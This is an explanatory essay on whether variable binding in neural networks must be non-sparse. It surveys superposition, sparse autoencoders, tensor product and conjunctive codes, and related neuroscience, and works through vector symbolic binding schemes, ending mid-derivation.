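# Is variable binding in neural networks inherently non-sparse?

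## What is variable binding, and what would it mean for it to be sparse?

Variable binding is the ability to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity when there are several of each. Someone who reads "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand" binds France to Alice and Thailand to Bob, and can then answer questions about either person. These pairings hold only for that sentence, and Bob may live in France in the next one. Neuroscientists know a version of this problem from vision, where separate groups of neurons respond to colour, orientation and motion, yet people easily see which colour goes with which object.

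The same problem arises in artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, mostly assume that a network's activity is "sparse", meaning that on any one input it breaks down into a few active parts out of a very large number of possible ones. It is unclear whether binding fits that assumption, partly because "sparse" has several meanings.

### Why a plain sum loses the pairing

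Take a picture of a green square and a blue circle. Suppose a network has one fixed vector for each of the four properties and represents the picture by adding them:

$$\text{green} + \text{square} + \text{blue} + \text{circle}$$

Adding the feature vectors for a picture of a blue square and a green circle gives blue + square + green + circle. A picture of a green square and a blue circle gives the same sum, because order does not matter in addition, so no later computation on that vector can tell the two pictures apart. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

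Networks do combine representations by adding them, at least roughly. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network one image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of the first two representations came close to the third. They also found that "elephant" plus "pink" comes close to "pink elephant". If both sums were exact, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same representation as a pink elephant with a plain ball. Because the sums are only approximate, the small difference could still encode which object is pink.

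*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable. Its feature code $F$ lists the properties present in a scene, and its object code $O$ lists the combinations of properties present. Binding information is the mutual information $I(O;Z)$ between the object code and a representation $Z$, and the part that goes beyond the features is $I(O;Z \mid F)$. Both pictures above have the same $F$, since all four properties are present in each, but they have different $O$. If the pictures are equally likely, telling them apart takes one bit of information, and the sum contains none of it.

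Huang and colleagues then measured binding information in vision transformers, networks that keep one vector for each patch of an image and one more that summarizes the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information. That information was largely quadratic, meaning that a probe had to multiply coordinates together to read it. The full set of patch vectors held nearly all of the binding information. So the loss occurs when a single vector has to describe the whole scene, and a network with many vectors can avoid most of it by spreading the information across them.

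### Features, the residual stream and attention

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, slightly changed, a layer's activity is a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product $\langle x, u_i \rangle$ gives back approximately $a_i$.

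Language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and turn each position $j$ that it can look back to into a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the weighted values go into the residual stream at position $i$:

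$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $W_O$ is another learned matrix. To answer "Where does Alice live?", some position has to put a large weight on "France" and a small one on "Thailand". Both are country names in clauses of the same form, so a query for "country" matches them equally well. The vectors must also contain something that links France to Alice. One candidate is a binding ID, a vector added to the representations of both the entity and its attribute.

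### Superposition and the condition for decoding it

The residual stream has some thousands of dimensions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the proposed way out: the network gives its features directions that are nearly orthogonal, of which a high-dimensional space has room for very many. The price is interference. Reading feature $i$ by inner product gives

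$$\langle x, u_i \rangle = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \langle u_j, u_i \rangle$$

and every other active feature contributes a term to the error. With few active features the error stays small.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this tradeoff in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were nearly always nonzero, the network stored the 5 most important and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than 5, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues don't study binding. They mention a red triangle beside a blue square, but treat it only as four features that occur together.

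Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, supplies a general condition. If at most $K$ of $M$ features are active on any input, a space of $d$ dimensions suffices to recover them when

$$d \geq C \cdot K \log(M/K)$$

for some constant $C$. Setting $C = 1$ and using natural logarithms gives a feel for the scale. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the right-hand side is about 920. With 1,000 active it is about 6,900, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a smaller Llama model. The total number of features enters only through a logarithm and is cheap. The number active at once is what costs.

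The condition also depends on the decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, note that $K\log(M/K)$ dimensions are enough only with a nonlinear decoder, which searches for the smallest set of coefficients that reproduces the vector. They prove that if one fixed linear map has to read every possible combination of $K$ features, the width must grow almost as $K^2$. For 100 active features out of a million, with constants dropped, their lower bound for a linear decoder is about 20,000 dimensions, compared with 920 for the nonlinear one.

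That is a worst case over all combinations. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires only that a linear decoder succeed with high probability on any one combination fixed in advance, when the directions are random. About $K \log M$ dimensions are then enough, but the constants matter a good deal. For a million features, no noise, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives roughly 1,500 dimensions for 10 active features and 15,000 for 100. The formula is deliberately conservative, but these figures are well above $K \log M$ alone.

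Trained directions are also not random. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can end up with similar directions. This helps the decoder on ordinary text but may hurt it on "Christmas in July". Binding requires combining features freely, including in unusual ways like this, so it may cause errors in a decoder that works well on typical inputs.

### Why sparsity is an assumption of the method

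To find features, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a dictionary $D$ of unit-length directions and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a combination $Dz$ with few nonzero entries in $z$. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\sum_{h} \lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A common variant keeps the few largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

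When the dictionary has more entries than $h$ has dimensions, infinitely many choices of $z$ reproduce the same $h$. Requiring sparsity selects one of them, but if the network's own code is not sparse, the selected $z$ may have nothing to do with it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) explicitly postulate that at most $K$ features are active on every input. Assuming also that the inputs are varied enough, they prove that the true dictionary is essentially unique. No other well-behaved dictionary can describe the activity exactly with a smaller maximum number of active features, and one with fewer entries must use at least twice as many at once on some inputs.

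They also tested the idea on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. This is decent evidence that something in those vectors is sparse, but weak evidence about binding, because the theory predicts recovery of the most common features first, and separate stable features for "green" and "square" would pass the test whether or not the vector preserved their pairing.

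Sparse output from an SAE is no evidence that the model's own code is sparse, since the SAE's training objective forces its output to be sparse. Good evaluation scores also need careful interpretation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The encoder above is one linear map followed by a ReLU, which according to Vompa leaves standard SAEs with the limits of linear decoding. Transformers can in principle run the stronger, iterative decoder over several layers. A model could therefore use features that its SAE cannot decode, so failing to find binding in an SAE would not settle whether the model's own code for it is sparse.

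### Compositional codes and maximally dense codes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that placing neural codes on a single line from sparse to dense mixes up two things. People who picture codes this way sometimes put binding towards the dense end. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which a few on-off neurons have to represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen items.

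A local code has sixteen neurons, one for each item, so only the "green square" neuron responds to a green square. A compositional code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and turns on two of them for each item. A maximally dense code has four neurons and uses all $2^4 = 16$ on-off patterns, one for each item. No neuron in it means "green" or "square" by itself.

Suppose each code has to represent two items at once, and a neuron is on if either item would turn it on. In the local code, the "green square" and "blue circle" neurons are both on, so the pairing is explicit. In the compositional code, four neurons are on, but they don't show which colour goes with which shape, as was true of the sum. The dense code does worst, because every pattern already stands for a single item. If green square is 0101 and blue circle is 0011, together they give 0111, which is the pattern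 for a different coloured shape.

Olah explains the conflict by counting patterns. A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If features can combine freely, each added feature doubles the number of patterns needed, so only $m$ features fit. If items never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so up to $2^m$ items fit. Superposition of sparse features lies between these extremes and is possible because most combinations never occur. In the example, the code with the fewest active neurons per item preserves the pairing and the densest code destroys it, so density alone does not help with binding. The drawback of the local code is that it needs one neuron for every combination.

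### Three senses of "sparse"

*Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) gives the usual machine learning definitions of population and lifetime sparsity. Population sparsity means that only a few features describe each input, and lifetime sparsity means that each feature describes only a few inputs. A computation has connection sparsity if few of its weights are nonzero.

Neuroscientists often put a number on the first two with a formula by Vinje and Gallant, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies to both:

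$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i (r_i^2/n)}{1 - 1/n}$$

The $r_i$ are the responses of $n$ units to one input for population sparsity, and the responses of one unit to $n$ inputs for lifetime sparsity. The value is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one response is nonzero.

The table below shows a made-up code with eight units and eight inputs, where 1 means that the unit is active.

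| Unit | Input 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Inputs on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
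| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 8 |
| **Active units** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | |

On input 1 the code is population-sparse, with two of the eight units active and $S$ about 0.86. One of those two is unit A, which is active on every input and so has a lifetime sparsity of 0. On input 8 every unit is active, so population sparsity is 0, yet units B to H are each active on only two inputs. Averaged over the whole table, the share of active entries is the same whether counted by rows or by columns, but the two kinds of sparsity can still differ because they depend on how the activity is spread. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a study of simulated visual neurons, reports that the two measures correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes.

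Unit A is the relevant one for binding because a signal for "belongs to the first entity mentioned" would be useful in almost any text that mentions an entity. Such a signal could be active nearly all the time, but it would add only one to the count of active features, which matters little for the decoding condition's limit on $K$.

Connection sparsity means having few nonzero weights, which is separate from how often units are active. A unit that detects "green and square" needs two incoming weights, however often it is active. The query-key comparison in attention depends on the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, whose entries may all be nonzero even when the input has few active features. That matrix can also have low rank, so that it compares only a few directions, without being sparse, because all its entries can still be nonzero.

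All three senses depend on what counts as a unit. Elhage and colleagues note that a code can use every neuron for every input and still have no superposition, for example if it is a rotation of a code with one neuron per feature. So "dense" means different things for vectors, latents and codes, and evidence for one kind of density is not evidence for the others. A dense vector has mostly nonzero coordinates, as residual stream vectors generally do, even when they are the sum of just two feature directions. A dense latent, such as unit A, is an SAE dictionary entry that is active on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than 10%. In a dense combinatorial code, such as Thorpe's four neurons, only whole patterns have meaning.

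The title question therefore splits into three claims about what binding requires, not only about what existing models do. This makes them easier to refute than to prove. One network that binds reliably and sparsely would refute a claim, but even many existing models that bind densely might only reflect how people happened to train them.

1. Population: a network that represents several pairings at once must have a large share of its features active. To test this, one increases the number of pairs and counts how many active features are needed to recover all of them.
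2. Lifetime: the features that carry binding must be active on a large share of inputs, because the network reuses them for whatever entities come along. The test is to find features whose removal makes the model mix up its pairings, then measure how often they are active in ordinary text.
3. Connections: finding the attribute that belongs to an entity must take many nonzero weights. Here the test is to train a network under a tight limit on nonzero weights and check whether it still answers "France" for Alice and, with the countries swapped, "Thailand".

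## Could a network keep a separate feature for every entity-attribute pair?

Thorpe's local code preserved which colour went with which shape because it had one neuron for each combination. A network could do the same for people and countries, with one feature for "Alice lives in France", another for "Alice lives in Thailand" and so on, and turn on only the features that match the text. A code with a separate unit or direction for each combination is called a conjunctive code. If a network can use one, two of the three claims about binding are false, because few features are active on any input and each feature is active on very few inputs.

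Conjunctive codes are also easy to compute with. Olah gives the example of a later neuron that responds to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. If each combination has its own unit, the neuron can do this with a weighted sum of those units.

### The tensor product code

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave conjunctive codes a general form. Each entity has a vector $e$ with $n$ entries and each attribute a vector $a$ with $m$ entries. Their tensor product $e \otimes a$ has $nm$ entries, one for every product $e_i a_j$. To represent several pairs, the network adds their tensor products:

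$$T = \sum_k e_k \otimes a_k$$

In the simplest case each entity and each attribute has a unit of its own. If Alice and France are both $(1,0)$ and Bob and Thailand are both $(0,1)$, the two possible pairings give

$$\text{Alice} \otimes \text{France} + \text{Bob} \otimes \text{Thailand} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Alice} \otimes \text{Thailand} + \text{Bob} \otimes \text{France} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

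with a row for each person and a column for each country. To look up where Alice lives, one multiplies the table by her vector:

$$e_{\text{Alice}}^\top T = \sum_k (e_{\text{Alice}} \cdot e_k)\, a_k$$

If the entity vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, every term except Alice's is zero, which leaves France. If they are only linearly independent, a different lookup vector for each entity still gives the exact answer.

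With 1,000 entities and 1,000 attributes, the code needs a million units. A text that states ten pairs activates ten of them, or 0.001%. If all pairs are equally common, each unit is active on one in every 100,000 such texts.

This sparsity depends on giving every entity and attribute its own unit, whereas Smolensky mainly had in mind codes in which every unit could take part in representing everything. If Alice is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and Bob is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, all four entries of the table for "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand" are nonzero. But this code is only a rotation of the earlier one, and two pair features are still active.

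With 100 possible relations between an entity and an attribute, such as "lives in" or "was born in", the code needs 100 million units, one for each triple. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) shows the same growth in general form. It represents a role with two parts $x$ and $y$ as the tensor $x \otimes y$, so binding a filler to that role gives a tensor with three indices. Nesting requires even more units. In "Alice thinks that Bob lives in France", a whole statement takes the place of the attribute, so the count becomes 1,000 people times 100 relations times 100 million inner statements, or $10^{13}$.

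Vectors that share units reduce the number of units needed, but that number still grows. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that five levels of nesting take about ten million units. That corresponds to only about 25 entries per level, since $25^5$ is about 9.8 million. Marcus called the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

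Storage is less of a problem than it looks from these numbers, because the pair features can share a space in superposition. Ignoring constants, $K$ active pairs out of $M$ need about $K \log(M/K)$ dimensions, which is about 115 for ten pairs out of a million and about 280 for ten out of $10^{13}$. Linear decoding takes more dimensions, but still far fewer than one per pair. Computing the right pair feature in one part of the network and reading it correctly in another is harder than storing it.

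### Pairs that never occurred in training

Suppose a network learns a separate feature for each entity-attribute pair, as it might learn one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If no training text puts Alice in Thailand, the network never learns a feature for that pair and cannot represent it. This is a serious objection because a text can state pairs that nobody has written down before.

The objection applies to conjunctions that a network learns one by one, but not to the tensor product, which computes the vector for Alice in Thailand from the vectors for Alice and Thailand. 2,000 learned vectors therefore determine all million pair vectors, including those for pairs absent from training. The network must also read the pairs by a rule. A later layer with a separately learned weight for each pair would have an untrained weight for a new pair, whereas multiplying by Alice's vector works for any country.

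McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks follow such a rule. They fitted the equation

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to the vectors that networks produce for structured inputs. Here $f_i$ is a filler, such as the word "scientist", $r_i$ is its role, such as "subject of the sentence", and $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a vector of the right size. When McCoy and colleagues put the fitted vectors in place of a network's own, its behaviour changed little or not at all. They found this kind of structure in small networks trained on lists and in seven language models. They could also edit it: after they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

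In the most relevant test, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked when "scientist" was the subject. If the model had an unrelated direction for each word in each role, an equation fitted to other pairs could not have predicted the missing one. They also doubt that the model has separate directions for each pair because it would have to learn a very large number of separate concepts.

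This is good evidence that language models build the vectors for these pairs by a common rule. It is weaker evidence about new pairs, because the pairing of scientist with subject was new only to the fitted equation. The language model had surely been trained on many sentences with a scientist as the subject. Grammatical roles are also few and the same in every text, unlike the people a text mentions.

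### Computing conjunctions without a neuron for each

The obvious way to compute the logical AND of two features is to use one neuron per pair. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each neuron needs only two nonzero input weights, but a million pairs require a million neurons.

AND alone does not bind features, because it detects whether both are present, not whether they belong together. If a text pairs ten entities with ten attributes and one vector contains all twenty features, then 100 entity-attribute ANDs are true, but only ten of them are right. The tensor product has the same limitation, because $(\text{Alice} + \text{Bob}) \otimes (\text{France} + \text{Thailand})$ contains all four pairs. So the network has to compute each AND where only one pair is present, for example separately for each clause, and then add the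 results.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ inputs with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active if at least two inputs in its subset are on. To find out whether inputs $j$ and $k$ are both on, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both.

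For example, suppose that each subset contains each input with a probability of 5% and that three inputs are on. If $j$ and $k$ are two of them, the average is 1.05, because $j$ and $k$ contribute 1 to every neuron's output and the third input adds 0.05 on average. If only $j$ is on, the average is 0.1, from the few subsets that contain one of the other two active inputs. If neither is on, it is below 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 separates the first case from the other two.

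Now suppose that $j$ and $k$ are both off but 40 other inputs are on. The average subset contains two of those, and the reading is about 1.1, higher than the 1 that should indicate that both $j$ and $k$ are on. The inputs must therefore be sparse, because when too many are on, inputs outside the pair activate the neurons.

In their abstract, Hänni and colleagues put the required number of neurons at about $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even for inputs in superposition. In their theorems, the number depends on the setting. A power of $\log m$ is enough if the inputs are not in superposition, and about $\sqrt{m}$ is enough for a one-layer network if they are. Deep networks with $m$ gates per layer have a width of about $m^{2/3}$ times the square of the number of active features, and they need extra layers to correct errors. For 2,000 inputs, $m^{2/3}$ is about 160, compared with almost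 two million pairs.

But these results describe how the number of neurons grows with the number of inputs, and they are little help in judging a network of a particular size. The proof for inputs outside superposition uses on the order of $\log^8 m$ neurons for $m$ inputs. With natural logarithms, $\log^8 m$ is about 11 million for 2,000 inputs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons.

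Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. Being able to read "Alice and France" from a network's activity therefore does not show that the network uses it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on such savings. Networks that compute different lists of $m'$ ANDs need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to specify the list. For almost all lists, this takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, so the network needs at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons if each weight holds a fixed number of bits. For a million ANDs, with constants dropped, that is about 14 million bits and 3,700 neurons. The number of dimensions needed just to store features grows only with $\log m'$, so computing features requires a much larger network than storing them.

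An earlier version of the all-pairs construction falls below this bound. Adler and Shavit point out that it kept its inputs and outputs out of superposition, which makes the task simpler. Their counting argument also assumes an arbitrary list. Computing every pair in a standard order is a single fixed task, so the argument sets no minimum for it. A general rule like the tensor product can save weights in this way.

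Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their bound, using about $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$ neurons when at most two inputs are active. Allowing $v$ active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about $v 2^v \log m$. For ten active inputs, $v2^v$ alone is 10,240, which is another reason to compute one pair at a time.

Part of Adler and Shavit's method gives each AND its own random code and sends both of the AND's inputs to that code. This works well if each input takes part in few ANDs, which for a million ANDs means at most about 32. They think most real cases are like this, but binding is an exception. If any of 1,000 people can live in any of 1,000 places, each input takes part in 1,000 ANDs. Then it is better to give each input a code and let the overlaps between codes serve many pairs, although this causes more background activity.

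### Dense circuits in trained networks

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on the all-pairs task to see whether they would find these constructions. A typical network had 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and a linear readout for the 4,950 pairs. Exactly three inputs were on in each example, and the inputs were not in superposition. The readout had plenty of weights, so only hidden neurons were scarce. Because most pairs were off in most examples, Newgas adjusted the training loss so that pairs with zero, one or two active inputs counted equally.

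The networks learned a different and much denser circuit, in which every neuron received every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took almost only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the weights are 1 or 0, and in wide layers nearly all are 0.

For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights. The table shows the output of a neuron from each group, with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off.

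| Inputs on | A: 0.1 and 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs disturb each neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons in each group, so much of the disturbance cancels. With other weights, the same four groups give any other logical function of the two inputs.

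Newgas explains the preference for density with a rough error calculation. In the sparse construction, only a small share of neurons read both inputs of a pair, so the output averages over few neurons. In the dense circuit, all neurons contribute, and the error variance is on the order of $s^2/d$ for $s$ active inputs and $d$ neurons. For small $s$, this is lower than in the sparse construction.

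The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sparse construction at this size, because its connections become sparse only in much wider layers. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to each input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, using natural logarithms.

Training also favours dense weights. Newgas used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so encourages spreading a computation over many small ones. With 4,950 neurons, a network could compute every pair exactly using one neuron per pair and two weights per neuron, but training did not produce this solution. So computing conjunctions does not require dense weights, but ordinary training may still produce them.

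With about ten or more active inputs, networks tended to learn worse solutions, particularly if they had no more neurons than inputs. Some learned to output about $0.4(v_i + v_j)$, a sum instead of a conjunction.

Features can therefore be sparsely active even when the weights that compute them are dense. In the main setup, three of 100 inputs are on and three of 4,950 ANDs are true, but the network uses all 100,000 input weights. The hidden neurons are not sparsely active either, since about 42% of them are active on an average input with the values in the table. A list of the active features would be very short, but no small subset of the connections computes any one of them.

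### The trade-off between binding and generalisation

A code that keeps pairs completely separate makes it harder to generalise. If "Alice lives in France" and "Bob lives in France" are unrelated features, a neuron that has learned to recognise France from Alice's feature won't recognise it from Bob's. An additive code represents a combination as the sum of vectors for its parts. France adds the same vector whoever lives there, so anything learned about it from Alice carries over to Bob, but the sum doesn't show which person lives in which country.

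The tensor product can lie anywhere between these extremes, depending on how similar the entity vectors are. Let $\rho$ be the inner product of Alice's and Bob's vectors, both of length 1. Looking up Alice then gives

$$e_{\text{Alice}}^\top T = \text{France} + \rho\,\text{Thailand}$$

while a detector for France that was trained on Alice responds to Bob living in France with $\rho$ times its usual strength. At $\rho = 0$ the lookup is clean but nothing carries over. At $\rho = 1$ everything carries over and the lookup returns both countries equally. With $\rho = 0.3$, France still stands out clearly, and the detector still responds somewhat to Bob.

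Animal brains seem to use this kind of compromise. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas in macaques. On each trial, a monkey saw two gambles in turn, one on each side of a screen, and then chose one by looking at it. To choose well, it had to bind each gamble's value to the correct side.

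For each brain area, Johnston and colleagues estimated the direction in which activity changed with the value of a left offer and the direction for a right offer. Parallel directions would mean an additive code, which cannot bind, while orthogonal directions would mean separate codes, which need a new set of directions for every position. In all five areas, the two directions were less similar than parallel directions would be, but they were still positively correlated everywhere except the posterior cingulate cortex. A classifier trained to tell high from low values on left offers also did better than chance on right offers.

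Their theory explains why the two goals conflict. In slightly different notation, let the activity for value $v$ at position $p$ be

$$x_{vp} = a_v + b_p + c_{vp}$$

where $a_v$ depends only on the value, $b_p$ only on the position and $c_{vp}$ on the combination. When two offers are added together, swapping their values leaves the sum of the $a$ and $b$ terms unchanged. Only the $c$ terms can reveal the swap, so the rate of misbinding depends only on how large these are compared with the noise. But large $c$ terms also make the effect of value differ between the two sides, which hurts generalisation.

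According to this theory, four of the five areas should bind value to side better than chance. The exception is the ventral striatum, where the researchers found no significant $c$ terms. They did not measure the misbinding rate directly, but the monkeys' mistakes give some support. When a monkey chose the worse offer, activity in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex was closer to the pattern for swapped sides. A third area showed no such effect, and the analysis covered only twelve recording sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate.

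For a simple task like this one, the theory allows many codes with low rates of both kinds of error. The range of such codes shrinks as the number of features or possible values per feature increases.

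## Can two sparse vectors be bound into one sparse vector?

The tensor product uses a separate unit for every combination of entries, so each level of nesting multiplies the number of units. A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) instead binds two vectors into a third of the same length, which it can bind again in the same way. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes about a dozen such schemes. Most of them use dense vectors, in which most or all entries are nonzero. If fixed-length binding worked only with dense vectors, that would be a good reason to expect dense binding in trained networks, since their width is also fixed.

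### Binding by multiplication

VSAs usually give each entity and attribute a long random vector. Such vectors are nearly orthogonal, so adding a new person requires a new vector but no new units. In Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme, all entries are 1 or −1, and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry (written $\odot$). The table shows an example with eight entries.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
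|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Alice ⊙ France | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thailand | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bob ⊙ Thailand | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of the two pairs | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum ⊙ Alice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

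We can look up where Alice lives by multiplying the sum by her vector again. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, this turns Alice ⊙ France into France and leaves a remainder from Bob's pair. The result, in the last row, has an inner product of 8 with France and 0 with Thailand, so France is the best match. Swapping the countries gives a different sum, (2, 2, 0, 0, −2, −2, 0, 0), so this code preserves the pairing, which a plain sum of the four vectors would lose.

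Short vectors rarely give such a clear result. With random vectors, the inner product with Thailand would not be exactly 0, and the vectors would have to be long for France to stand out reliably.

Kanerva's Binary Spatter Code uses XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. This is the same operation in another notation, with 0 in place of 1 and 1 in place of −1. Plate's Holographic Reduced Representations use real numbers and circular convolution:

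$$z_j = \sum_{k} b_k\, a_{(j-k) \bmod d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Kleyko and colleagues point out that these operations all compress the tensor product. The elementwise product keeps only the diagonal of the table of products $a_i b_j$, while circular convolution adds up the entries along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges.

None of these operations works well on sparse vectors. Unbinding by multiplication works only if the Alice vector has no zeros, because a zero erases France's entry at that position. Suppose each vector has 1,000 entries, of which 20 are 1 and the rest are 0. The elementwise product of two such vectors has 0.4 nonzero entries on average, so it is usually all zeros. Circular convolution spreads 400 nonzero products over 1,000 positions, so about 330 entries of the result are nonzero.

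XOR can double the density of sparse vectors, as *Efficient Context-Preserving Encoding and Decoding of Compositional Structures Using Sparse Binary Representations* (2025) notes. Two sparse vectors rarely have a 1 in the same place, so XOR keeps nearly all the active units of both, much like their plain sum. Adding several such results together therefore loses the information about which vectors were paired.

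### The sparse code behind a dense product

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, showed that the dense product has a sparse description. Suppose that two dense vectors are each a sum of a few features:

$$x = \Phi a, \qquad y = \Psi b$$

The columns of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are random vectors of 1s and −1s, one for each of $M$ features, and $a$ and $b$ have only $K$ nonzero entries each. Entry $i$ of the elementwise product is then

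$$(x \odot y)_i = \Big(\sum_l \Phi_{il} a_l\Big)\Big(\sum_k \Psi_{ik} b_k\Big) = \sum_{l,k} \Phi_{il}\Psi_{ik}\; a_l b_k$$

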